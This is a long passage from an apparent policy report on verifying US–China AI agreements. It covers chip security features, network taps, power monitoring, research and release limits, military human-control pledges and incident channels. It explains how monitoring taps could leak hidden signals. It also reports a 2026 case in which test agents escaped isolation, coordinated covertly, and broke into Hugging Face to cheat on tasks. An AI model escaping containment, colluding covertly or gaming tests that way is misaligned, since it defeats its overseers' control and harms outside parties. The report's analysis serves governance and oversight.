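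A chip's own security features can help show what it is running. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. With confidential computing, the chip encrypts the data it is working on and signs a statement of what it is running. Some versions are already common, and Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually give the most precise view of a chip's work. But the inspector has to trust whoever designed and made the chip. Researchers have hidden a flaw in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

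Another approach is to make forbidden training impractical. In training, all the chips must keep combining their changes to the weights, whereas a small group can run inference by itself. Inspectors could therefore let chips communicate quickly within small groups but only slowly between groups. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits separated training from inference, and says that Amodo has built a prototype that restricts the connections of individual server trays. The limits require no access to anyone's data, but they would work less well against the scattered training that Rahman studied, in which groups of chips exchange updates only occasionally.

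Power meters can show roughly how heavily the chips are being used, and inspectors can compare that with the declared work. On a large site, even a 10% error could leave room for a prohibited training run. In the example with 100,000 H100s, 10% of a year's computation is 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for a whole run above a limit of 10²⁶.

Inspectors can also make the operator prove that it has erased a machine's memory. They fill the memory with random data and then demand pieces of that data at short notice. If the operator has kept a hidden model there, some of the random data will be missing. Filling the fast memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours. The operator could cheat by fetching the missing data from another server. This takes one or two millionths of a second, about ten times as long as reading it locally. Cankaya knows of no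 demonstration that an inspector can detect the extra delay over a network.

### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues group the possible checks into six layers. If fully developed, each layer would cover both checking declared work and searching for undeclared work.

| Layer | What it contributes | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Some versions common; versions fit for a treaty need new designs | Untrusted suppliers; old chips may need replacing |
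| Network taps | Traffic to compare with the declared work | Can be added to existing chips; needs more development | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Power meters and similar sensors | An estimate of total work, backed by repeating samples of it | Can be added to existing chips; technical problems unsolved | Small violations fit within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Ready to set up | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
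| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Simple, with precedents | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies, hacking and intercepted signals | In use; may not need the other side's consent | Others cannot easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

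Estimates of how long that will take cover different stages. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration of their network tap in a few months. Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure new chips would take more than three years, including installation. Harack and colleagues allowed five years for rules on data-centre computation as a whole. They think many agreements need no speculative technology, though some need major investment in equipment.

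The six layers may offer less protection than six independent chances of detection would, because some of them could fail together. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent". If three layers each have a 50% chance of exposing a violation, the combined chance is 87.5% when their failures are unrelated, but only 50% when they always fail together. Whistleblowing, interviews and spying could all fail against one small, loyal team. Taps and power meters could also fail together, because both may rely on the same trusted computers to repeat samples of the work.

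### The pilots of 2026

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' method on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and memory erasure. Its published description covers the design but gives no test results.

Lucid Computing's pilot relies more on the chips' own security features. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute that runs real work on them. The first tests concern three claims:

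- **Where the chips are.** A separate control board starts before the rest of the server, checks its components and gives it an identity that inspectors can match to a location.
- **What they are doing.** Another device compares a signed list of jobs with measurements of power use and network traffic.
- **Which model they are running.** The processors' confidential-computing features sign a statement identifying it.

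The institute's team will attack the system, using methods such as swapping the chips that hold the start-up software, falsifying power readings and sending data by hidden routes. Lucid will not see the attack plan in advance. Lucid aims to estimate computation from power use to within 10%, detect any server moved without permission, and fix every serious security flaw the team finds. The project is due to last 18 months.

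Lucid has so far published a plan but no findings. The company says the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack", and that nobody has solved how to scale it from 16 chips to 100,000. The third claim also depends on trusting the companies that make the processors. A friendly government may accept that, but Beijing would have reason to doubt a signature from an American chip, as Washington would one from a Huawei chip. Lucid plans to reduce this dependence by adding a system that repeats samples of the work.

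The pilots are meant to fill gaps in development and testing. Lucid Computing summarises an assessment by Amodo, which found that the algorithms for repeating a data centre's work had advanced well, but that the security of the computers that would do this, the installation of taps and the physical protection of sites were all "not on track". Nobody had begun testing such a system by attacking it. Lucid's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers researchers free use of a cabinet in a data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their findings, but doesn't guarantee them AI chips. IFP wants the US government and industry to go further and build a complete data centre whose work outsiders can verify.

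### Monitoring equipment as a spy

The operator has as much reason as the inspector to worry about the taps, which Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* calls a critical point of failure for both sides. A tap placed where the data centre decrypts its traffic can read every customer's requests. If the inspector's government built the tap, the operator needs proof that it sends out only hashes.

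Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues would provide that proof with a glass splitter, which gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator computes the same hashes from its own records and can see if the tap has sent anything else. The tap might still signal secretly by varying the timing or brightness of its light, so a device belonging to the operator receives the hashes and sends them on at a fixed pace. A second splitter lets the inspector's equipment confirm that the operator's device has not altered the hashes. Both sides then need to trust only the glass splitters, which they can examine under a microscope.

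The operator could also misuse the taps by hiding messages in the routine labels that computers attach to network traffic. The proposed device overwrites those labels with random numbers. For each one, both sides commit to a random number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side can choose the result. Nobody has yet built and tested the whole device. It would be useless if the operator had another way to communicate with its servers, such as radio signals or small changes in the power supply.

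Some leakage from the operator's servers may be tolerable. Cankaya thinks inspectors could realistically keep hidden channels below a few thousand bits a second. At 1,000 bits a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, though a short answer to a military question could leak within seconds. Leakage to the inspector is more serious, because the computers that repeat the work handle the operator's weights and customer data, and even a few bits could matter. A faked fault in an inspector's computer could transmit one bit, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to accept before investigating. The room holding these computers may need only three racks, so the operator could guard it much more closely than a whole data centre. But an operator with many sites would need such a room at each one, or would have to send its secrets elsewhere in encrypted form.

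Some monitoring equipment could also give its controller power over the other country's AI. If a chip blocks work that breaks the rules, whoever writes its instructions can decide what counts as breaking them. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any block. Even with that safeguard, the Chinese government would find a tap that only sends hashes easier to accept than a chip with an off switch. In 2025 it questioned Nvidia about whether someone could shut down the company's H20 chips remotely.

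## Limits on research, released models and weapons

Counting chips and checking what they run would do little to confirm promises about ideas, published models or weapons software. American officials say Xi accepted one promise about military AI in November, which was to keep humans in control. That promise is among the hardest to check.

### Why a few people can find a better algorithm

A better training method may take only a page to describe. A small team can find it, and anyone who hears about it can use it. In 2017, eight researchers, most of them at Google, described the transformer in a short paper, and developers around the world soon adopted it.

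Researchers often need only a few chips to test their ideas. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a June 2026 paper by Aaron Scher of MIRI, cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers made about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would do that much computation in under four days. MIRI's draft agreement would not require anyone to register a cluster that small or report a training run that small, and Scher knows of no method that could find all such clusters.

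However, small experiments are not always enough, because many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale, and some of the most important innovations help much more in large training runs than in small ones. A secret team that wanted to overtake the frontier would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to find. A ban on research could therefore miss many small projects and still slow progress, as long as the limits on large runs held.

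### What MIRI would restrict, and how

The paper starts from the research limits in MIRI's draft agreement, which cover work that would advance general-purpose AI or undermine inspections. Scher deliberately leaves open where to draw the line between restricted and permitted research. Negotiators would have to draw it, because a faster way to train a medical model may also be a faster way to train any model.

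Scher catalogues 28 methods, aimed at four targets.

| Target | Examples | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblowers, interviews, spying, search warrants, sting operations | The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff | Someone has to find the project or report it |
| Declared laboratories | AI review of code, resident auditors, monitored work devices, advance registration of research plans | Full-time inspectors have worked at every US nuclear power plant since 1978 | Staff could do forbidden work elsewhere |
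| Declared chips | Review of training code, screening of AI agents' work, a list of approved models | Cloud companies look for unauthorised cryptocurrency mining | Undeclared chips escape |
| Spread of knowledge and models | Secrecy about algorithms, protection of model weights | US law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the start | Company security probably would not stop a major government |

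He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would work best against secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could add asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Interviews are less dependable, though a suspicious answer could prompt a closer look. Scientists have not established that lie detectors work for screening.

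The more people know about a secret project, the more likely it is that someone will report it. *Article IX*, a draft treaty text with commentary, cites a 2025 interview in which the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to build a frontier model. If each member of a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 78% with 150 members and 14% with 15.

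Making the research a crime would also discourage people from doing it. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The law would deter a company or a rogue academic much more than a secret government project, whose staff would expect the government to protect them.

One of the paper's better ideas is to have inspectors check the code of every training run on declared chips for undeclared methods. This would make a stolen or secretly discovered algorithm less useful, because a cheat could copy it in seconds but then use it only on hidden chips.

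Inspectors could also test finished models for improvements that the permitted compute and methods do not explain. Such a result would justify an investigation but would not prove a breach.

### When AI does the research

Unlike a person, an AI agent needs chips even to think about a forbidden algorithm. As agents take over research, more of it becomes inference, which inspectors could in principle monitor. Software in declared data centres could screen the agents' instructions and output for forbidden work. This would also raise fewer objections than reading human scientists' messages.

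Many AI companies already screen requests for prohibited uses, so they could fairly easily add AI research to the list. It would be much harder to prove to a rival government that the screening covered everything, or to stop an agent from disguising research as ordinary programming.

Automation also removes potential whistleblowers. Today a secret project needs both chips and rare experts. If AI could do all the work, the project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. In the example above, there would be a 5% chance each year that a whistleblower would expose a project with five human members. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem, and thinks it would get worse if AI became good at research before an agreement began.

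One remedy would be to prevent developers from building models that are good at AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of the models' training data. That would have been more useful before companies began to automate their own research. Scher also admits that governments could abuse many of his methods to spy on people or suppress legitimate science, and he is unsure how easy a ban would be to verify.

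### What a release rule could still do

A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality immediately, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Moonshot could not disable Kimi K3.1 Pro in this way, because other people hold copies of the weights.

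Those people can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model a little further. Fine-tuning takes so little compute that Harack and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to govern fully once weights have spread. Researchers have had some success in making models that resist fine-tuning. But testers use fine-tuning to uncover hidden abilities, so this resistance could also help a developer conceal them.

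A release rule therefore has to work before publication. It might require safety tests, or a delay during which hospitals and banks could use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. Breaches would be easy to detect, since anyone can download an open-weight model and test it. But by then the harm could not be undone, and the government responsible could claim the weights were stolen. The two sides would need to agree in advance on a penalty severe enough to deter the first breach, and on how well companies must guard unreleased weights.

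China already has some of the legal means to impose such limits. On 16 October it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on especially sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Six days later, an account linked to state television said that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, because such use would remain exempt.

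The Chinese controls are meant to keep valuable technology in the country, but a government could add a safety test to the same registration step. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not decided how far to restrict releases. In July Xi called for both open source and "security and controllability". In the United States, according to Vagle (2026) in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, it is unclear whether the constitutional protection of free speech covers model weights.

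Governments could still control where people run a model after its release. Harack and colleagues suggest that declared data centres could identify each model by a digital fingerprint and refuse to run any that inspectors had not approved. This would not cover private computers, but the largest models need more hardware than a private computer has. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, more than twice the number at which MIRI's draft would require registration. Users could use fewer chips by compressing the model or accepting slower answers.

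### Why a weapon looks the same either way

About 40 countries have armed drones. A drone that waits for a person's command can be physically identical to one that chooses its own targets, because only the software differs. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to reject software inspections as far too intrusive. Even if they allowed inspections, they could install a different version soon after the inspectors left. Armed forces update their software often, so they would be unlikely to accept a ban on updates.

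Command systems present the same difficulty. A screen that recommends targets looks the same whether an officer studies each target or approves them all within seconds. Nuclear command is even more secret. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter, which could pass the launch decision to duty officers in a bunker if an attack cut off the country's leaders. Western analysts learned of it only in the early 1990s and have disagreed about how much of it was automatic.

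Harack and colleagues consider several ways to check mobile devices that carry AI. A state could show that the AI has no connection to the trigger, though a computer elsewhere might then send the order to fire. It could also show that the device has too little computing power to act alone. Both checks seem technically possible, but almost any design detail they revealed could help an enemy defeat the weapon. Proving that an approved model is installed, and stays installed, would need hardware that does not yet exist. Because of these obstacles, they rated detailed rules on AI weapons the least verifiable.

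Altmann proposes checking attacks afterwards. The control station would record what the operator saw and ordered, and would film the operator's hands. The drone would record when it fired. Each would compute a hash of its record, and the station would immediately send its hash to the drone to show that the two were in contact. Inspectors would collect the hashes and could check the original records against them months later.

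Matching hashes would not prove that the operator's judgment mattered, and a state could refuse to produce the records. The scheme also requires a working radio link, but armies want drones that can fight without one, in part because an enemy can jam it.

Even without the owner's help, a drone's wreckage could provide evidence of whether it acted autonomously. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that a drone with no means of receiving commands almost certainly did, whereas one without a specialised AI chip probably did not. Hundreds of drones that adapt together to events are also unlikely to each have a human operator. However, such clues appear only after fighting starts, and advanced drones may destroy themselves.

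### What would show that the human-control pledge was kept

Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how November's pledge would work. Several kinds of evidence could help an outsider judge the pledge.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it would leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules and weapons reviews | Designers and commanders must provide for human decisions | Whether secret orders differ |
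| Training and exercises | Officers practise approving or stopping attacks | Whether they would do so in a war |
| Sealed records and wreckage | How particular attacks happened | Attacks with no surviving record |
| Defectors and intercepted orders | A hidden policy of automatic attack | Whether one source is reliable |

China can look for signs that the United States is following its own rules. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes a Pentagon directive that requires designs to let commanders use "appropriate levels of human judgment". If a weapon cannot finish an attack in the time its commander intended, it must stop or seek further human input. Before armed forces deploy it, they need a legal review, realistic tests, and suitable training and doctrine. China could publish similar rules, and each side could invite the other to watch exercises.

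This would show that both forces were preparing to keep the pledge, and peacetime evidence can establish little more than that. For nuclear weapons, examining records after a launch would be too late.

### Whether an unverifiable promise is worth having

Harack and colleagues argue that an agreement is unlikely to change much if nobody can detect breaches. The earlier repeated-game formula leads to the same conclusion. If the victim never notices a breach, the delay *L* is infinite and the condition becomes *R* ≥ *T*, so a state keeps its promise only if it has nothing to gain by breaking it.

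The Biological Weapons Convention supports the sceptics. While the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, some of its scientists assumed the Americans were cheating too, so the treaty did not even reassure them. States can also break promises about conduct when keeping them becomes a disadvantage. In the 1930s the major naval powers agreed that submarines would not sink merchant ships before getting the crews to safety. Germany abandoned the rule early in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

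The case for such promises is that they can change what governments and armies want to do. ICRAC (2018), a group of experts who campaign for limits on military robots, argues that even a declaration would set a standard and allow time for more detailed rules. Once an army has designed its weapons and trained its officers to require human approval, reversing the policy costs money and involves many people, any of whom might object or reveal the change. A rival that sees these preparations may also feel less pressure to automate its own forces.

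Some arms control promises have lasted with little verification. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) says that states generally rely on reciprocity to enforce arms control, and counts the bans on blinding lasers and exploding bullets among its successes. In autumn 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. The two countries removed thousands from service, though American officials later accused Russia of not keeping all its promises. Both leaders had their own reasons to act, since the Soviet Union was falling apart and its weapons were at risk.

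In these cases, the armed forces gave up little by keeping the promise. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that November's pledge had "nothing to do with competition". That is plausible for a decision to start a major operation, where waiting for a general's approval is rarely a disadvantage. It is much less plausible for air defence or drone battles, where a machine can react in a fraction of a second and the side that waits for a person may lose.

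## Handling incidents and suspected violations

Two governments can come into conflict over an incident that neither intended. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another American company's servers. If that company had been Chinese, Beijing might have seen the break-in as a deliberate attack.

### What an incident channel has to settle

When the United States and China agreed in September to open an incident channel, they published no rules for it. Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the wider dialogue should help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that officials were due to discuss communication protocols in Shenzhen. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would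 staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments wrote within five months of the Chernobyl meltdown in 1986, shows what such rules can look like. A state must give notice at once if a radioactive release may cross its border and endanger another country. The state reports the time, place and nature of the accident, then its likely cause and how the release is likely to spread. The receiver may use the information freely unless the sender marks it confidential. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, and armed forces would probably want the same exemption for military AI.

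| Question | Possible rule for AI | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a notice? | An AI system acts without permission outside its developer's network, or a thief copies a frontier model's weights | The developer may not notice |
| Who sends it? | A government office with staff on duty day and night | It depends on companies to report promptly |
| What does it contain? | What happened, whether it is still happening, and what to look for | Technical details can help an attacker |
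| How fast? | Within hours of discovery, with corrections later | Early facts are often wrong |
| What may the receiver do? | Protect its own networks, but not publish the notice or use it in an attack | The sender cannot check |

The trigger for a notice is the hardest of these to set. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that milder versions of the July incident have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If each one required a notice, each government would give its rival a running list of its own companies' weaknesses.

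### Crisis lines that worked and lines nobody answered

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode Nikita Khrushchev's first offer of a settlement. The two governments set up a direct teleprinter link the next year. Written messages gave translators time and left less room for mishearing. In the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israel attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and US aircraft took off towards it. Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to help the ship. An AI notice would likewise explain something the other side can see and might misread.

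The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with more routine dangers. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The agreement banned mock attacks and required ships to signal what they were about to do. Officers from the two navies also met every year to review recent incidents. Serious incidents became rarer but did not stop. In 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

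The military lines between the United States and China have a worse record. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American officials spent hours trying to find someone in Beijing who would talk to them. The two defence ministries opened a direct line in 2008. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that the lines had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call.

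One likely reason is that Chinese officers need approval from above before they speak. Beijing also suspends military contact as a form of protest, as it did in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. An AI channel could avoid some of this by carrying routine messages, as the American and Soviet nuclear risk reduction centres did with notices of missile launches from the late 1980s. Staff who handle messages every week are more likely to be at their desks in a crisis. A warning that lists suspicious network addresses is also useful even if nobody replies to it. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the Americans kept chip export controls out of their alert proposal, which makes it a little less likely that a dispute over chips will shut down the channel.

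### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in a closed environment, with some safeguards switched off. The agents could reach one shared server, which supplied software packages. They used it to leave notes for one another, found flaws in it and got onto the internet through it. METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated through the server.

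The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Some of its tasks were impossible, and the agents guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers. They found login credentials that users had exposed online, ran their own code on Hugging Face's live servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI later published a technical report with a timeline of the incident.

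| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through the package server | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging notes and going online without permission |
| 27 June | Agents probe OpenAI's research network | Staff trace the activity to the hacking test and let it continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the package server | Security staff take it offline, but their leaders do not grasp that agents are cooperating |
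| 8 July | Agents get online again, a day after the tests resume | Nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | The public, but not who did it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether its own data is safe | OpenAI does not suspect its own models |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and find the link | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
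| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |

No government channel existed then. Even with a fast one, if the duty to notify had begun when OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked an outsider, Beijing would have heard on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and only one day before everyone else. If the duty had begun when AI agents took over part of their developer's own systems, Beijing could have heard on 5 July, six days before the break-in. But that rule would require a company to report internal failures to a foreign rival before its own managers understood them. Governments could start from a list of triggers similar to the one OpenAI is now drawing up for internal escalation, which includes attempts to escape a test and unauthorised coordination between agents.

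A useful first notice on 20 July might have read: *AI agents in an American company's security test left their closed environment and broke into at least one other company. No government directed them. The company has stopped the test. We do not yet know whether they reached systems in China. Please check your records for the attached network addresses. We will report again within 48 hours.*

The notice should have left out the model's design, the agents' full transcripts and any unpatched flaw. The package server ran Artifactory, a commercial product that other companies also use, so details of the flaws would have given Chinese hackers a way into American networks until its maker issued a fix. After that, the details would have helped Chinese companies protect themselves. A later notice could also have explained the cause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*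 (2026) reports that OpenAI found its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the agents' behaviour. Chinese developers could check their own training for the same mistake.

Beijing would have had to take the second sentence of that notice on trust. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was published on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI's own disclosure. The three outside investigators spent six days investigating at OpenAI. Their work covered events from 26 June to 13 July, so it leaves out the signs in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. They also work for American organisations. Independent evidence can support a notice, but it will rarely be ready in time to calm a crisis.

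### Why most alarms may be false

Governments that agree to limits also have to deal with signs of cheating. Suppose inspectors examine 1,000 cases, such as unexplained power use at a data centre, and 5% are violations. Their test catches 90% of the violations (45 of 50) and wrongly flags 10% of the other cases (95 of 950). Only 45 of the 140 flagged cases, or 32%, are violations. If only 1% of the cases examined were violations, about one flagged case in 12 would be a violation.

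Monitoring can produce false alarms. In August 1997 American officials suspected that Russia had secretly tested a nuclear weapon in the Arctic, because instruments had picked up a tremor while there was activity at the test site. Seismologists placed the tremor under the sea, about 130 kilometres from the site, and an expert panel later agreed that it was not a nuclear explosion.

How sure a government should be before it acts depends on what a mistake would cost. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, *C* the harm of punishing an innocent state and *H* the harm of ignoring a real violation, punishment makes sense when

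*p*/(1 − *p*) > *C*/*H*.

After one alarm the left side is 45/95, or 0.47, so punishment is justified only if ignoring a violation would be more than twice as bad as punishing an innocent state. If inspectors then apply a second, independent test of the same quality to the 140 flagged cases, it flags about 40 of the 45 violations but fewer than ten of the 95 innocent cases, so 81% of the remaining alarms are real. Punishment is then justified even if penalizing an innocent state would be four times as bad as ignoring a violation. The second test helps much less if whatever caused the first test's false alarms also triggers the second.

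States should therefore start with responses that do little harm if the alarm is false, such as asking a question. The simple strategy from the repeated game, racing forever after the first sign of cheating, would be disastrous here. If there were a 10% chance of a false alarm each year, two honest states following this strategy would abandon their agreement after ten years on average.

### Asking, then inspecting

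The United States and the Soviet Union took questions about compliance to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body they set up in 1972 that met in private. In 1973 the Americans asked about what looked like extra missile silos. The Soviets replied that these were launch-control posts, and American intelligence eventually agreed. The Soviets complained in turn that shelters over American silos were blocking their satellites' view, and the Americans made the shelters smaller.

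The commission did worse with a deliberate breach. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defence did not allow one. The Soviet government insisted that it was for tracking spacecraft and did not admit the violation until 1989. An AI agreement would need a much faster way to resolve suspected violations.

If an explanation is unconvincing, inspectors can ask to visit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. No state used this power in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that demands an inspection may have to reveal how it got its information, and it risks facing a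 demand in return. If the inspectors find nothing, a state that hid a violation can also claim it was cleared.

### The response articles in MIRI's draft

Article X of the MIRI draft covers inspections, Article XI covers disputes, and Article XII covers the use of force. Scher and colleagues took much of the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but shortened the time allowed for an explanation from ten days to five because AI develops faster.

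| Step | Rule in the draft | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The accused state acknowledges a complaint within 36 hours and explains within five days | Nobody, but the answer may be empty |
| Challenge inspection | Access within 24 hours of the council's decision; at most 20 a year in each country | Either the United States or China |
| Penalties | Extra monitoring, surrender of chips, a call for sanctions | Either the United States or China |
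| "Protective Actions" | Cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or military attack, as a last resort | Nobody beforehand; the council reviews them afterwards |

The 24-hour delay matters less for hardware than for data. Officials may watch the site and search departing vehicles during the delay, so an operator could not easily remove thousands of chips, but it could delete files in seconds. The annual limit means clarification has to settle most cases. If one country produced 140 alarms in a year, inspectors could follow up only one in seven.

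The veto is a more serious weakness. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, whereas the draft requires the whole council to approve one. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, so either could refuse an inspection of its own territory and then block any finding against itself. The other could still impose sanctions or use force without the council's approval. The draft is therefore weakest on inspections and findings, the steps that would help a government avoid a war. Adopting the convention's voting rule and adding a few neutral states to the council would help.

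Leaving the agreement would not remove the threat of force. A state would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and use that time to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government that wanted to leave because it no longer trusted its rival would be unlikely to do this. Scher and colleagues admit that such barriers are hard to build, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and sanctions did not stop its programme. They suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut off the other's chips. A false alarm or a hacker could then do enormous damage.

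### Whether a treaty should authorise force

Scher and colleagues note that most agreements don't mention military action. They prefer to mention it explicitly because a clear threat deters better, particularly when a government wrongly thinks superintelligence would benefit it. A written rule can also restrain the attacker. Under the draft, a state that takes military action must announce its purpose as soon as security permits, keep its action proportionate, take no territory and stop once the danger has passed. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

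The legal basis is doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether it covers an imminent attack, and training a model is a long way from an armed attack. The Charter also overrides any conflicting treaty.

Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Neither Iran nor Iraq could retaliate with nuclear weapons, as China and the United States could. A strike can also backfire. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor contributed to Saddam Hussein's expansion of a secret weapons programme. The draft also requires only "credible evidence" of a violation. A government that acted on a single alarm like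 the one in the worked example would hit an innocent target about two times in three.

The case for including force is strongest when the target is a small state or a company that defies both the United States and China. If one of those two powers bombed the other's data centre, it could rely very little on the other's promise not to retaliate.

### Whether to help or to punish

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally mean to keep the treaties they sign. When states fail to do so, the usual reasons are unclear wording, a lack of money or administrative capacity, and the time it takes to change an economy. Because sanctions are costly and governments seldom impose them, the Chayeses recommended openness, help and persuasion.

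George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states may comply well with agreements because they mostly promise what they would have done anyway. They called an agreement deep if it greatly changes what states would otherwise do. States can gain more by cheating on deeper agreements, so those agreements need stronger penalties.

Suppose that restraint of size *x* lowers a state's payoff by *x*² and raises its rival's by 4*x*. If both practise restraint of size 1, each gains 3 and could gain another 1 by cheating. At size 2, each gains 4 and could gain another 4 by cheating. Doubling the restraint therefore makes the agreement only a third more valuable but quadruples the reward for cheating. False alarms make this worse. If inspectors catch 90% of cheaters and wrongly accuse 10% of honest states, cheating raises a state's chance of being penalised by 80 percentage points,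 so a penalty *F* deters it only if 0.8*F* is at least *x*². At size 2, the penalty must be at least 5, and false alarms reduce an honest state's payoff by 0.5 on average, an eighth of its gain. At size 1, a penalty of 1.25 is enough, and the average loss is only about 4% of the gain.

The July incident looks like the kind of failure that Chayes and Chayes had in mind. Nobody at OpenAI wanted it to happen, and staff missed the warnings because they did not understand what they were seeing. Washington would have had a reason to keep quiet if it had expected a penalty for reporting the incident. A dialogue and an incident channel require so little that help and openness should be enough to maintain them. For the same reason, if both governments keep these promises, that will be weak evidence that they would keep a limit on training. MIRI's halt would be about as deep as an agreement can get,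 and it is hard to believe that persuasion alone would keep states in compliance.

Governments have sometimes combined help with the threat of penalties. In the mid-1990s Russia said it could not stop making ozone-destroying chemicals by the Montreal Protocol's deadline. The other parties offered money to close the factories but kept the option of trade restrictions, and production ended in 2000. An AI agreement could likewise reduce penalties for a state that reports a breach promptly, stops it and opens its records. It could not waive them altogether, because a government could then finish a forbidden training run and report it as an accident. Even if the breach was an accident, the state would have to delete the model with inspectors present, so that it did not benefit from the breach.

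## Whether each government can bind its companies and its successors

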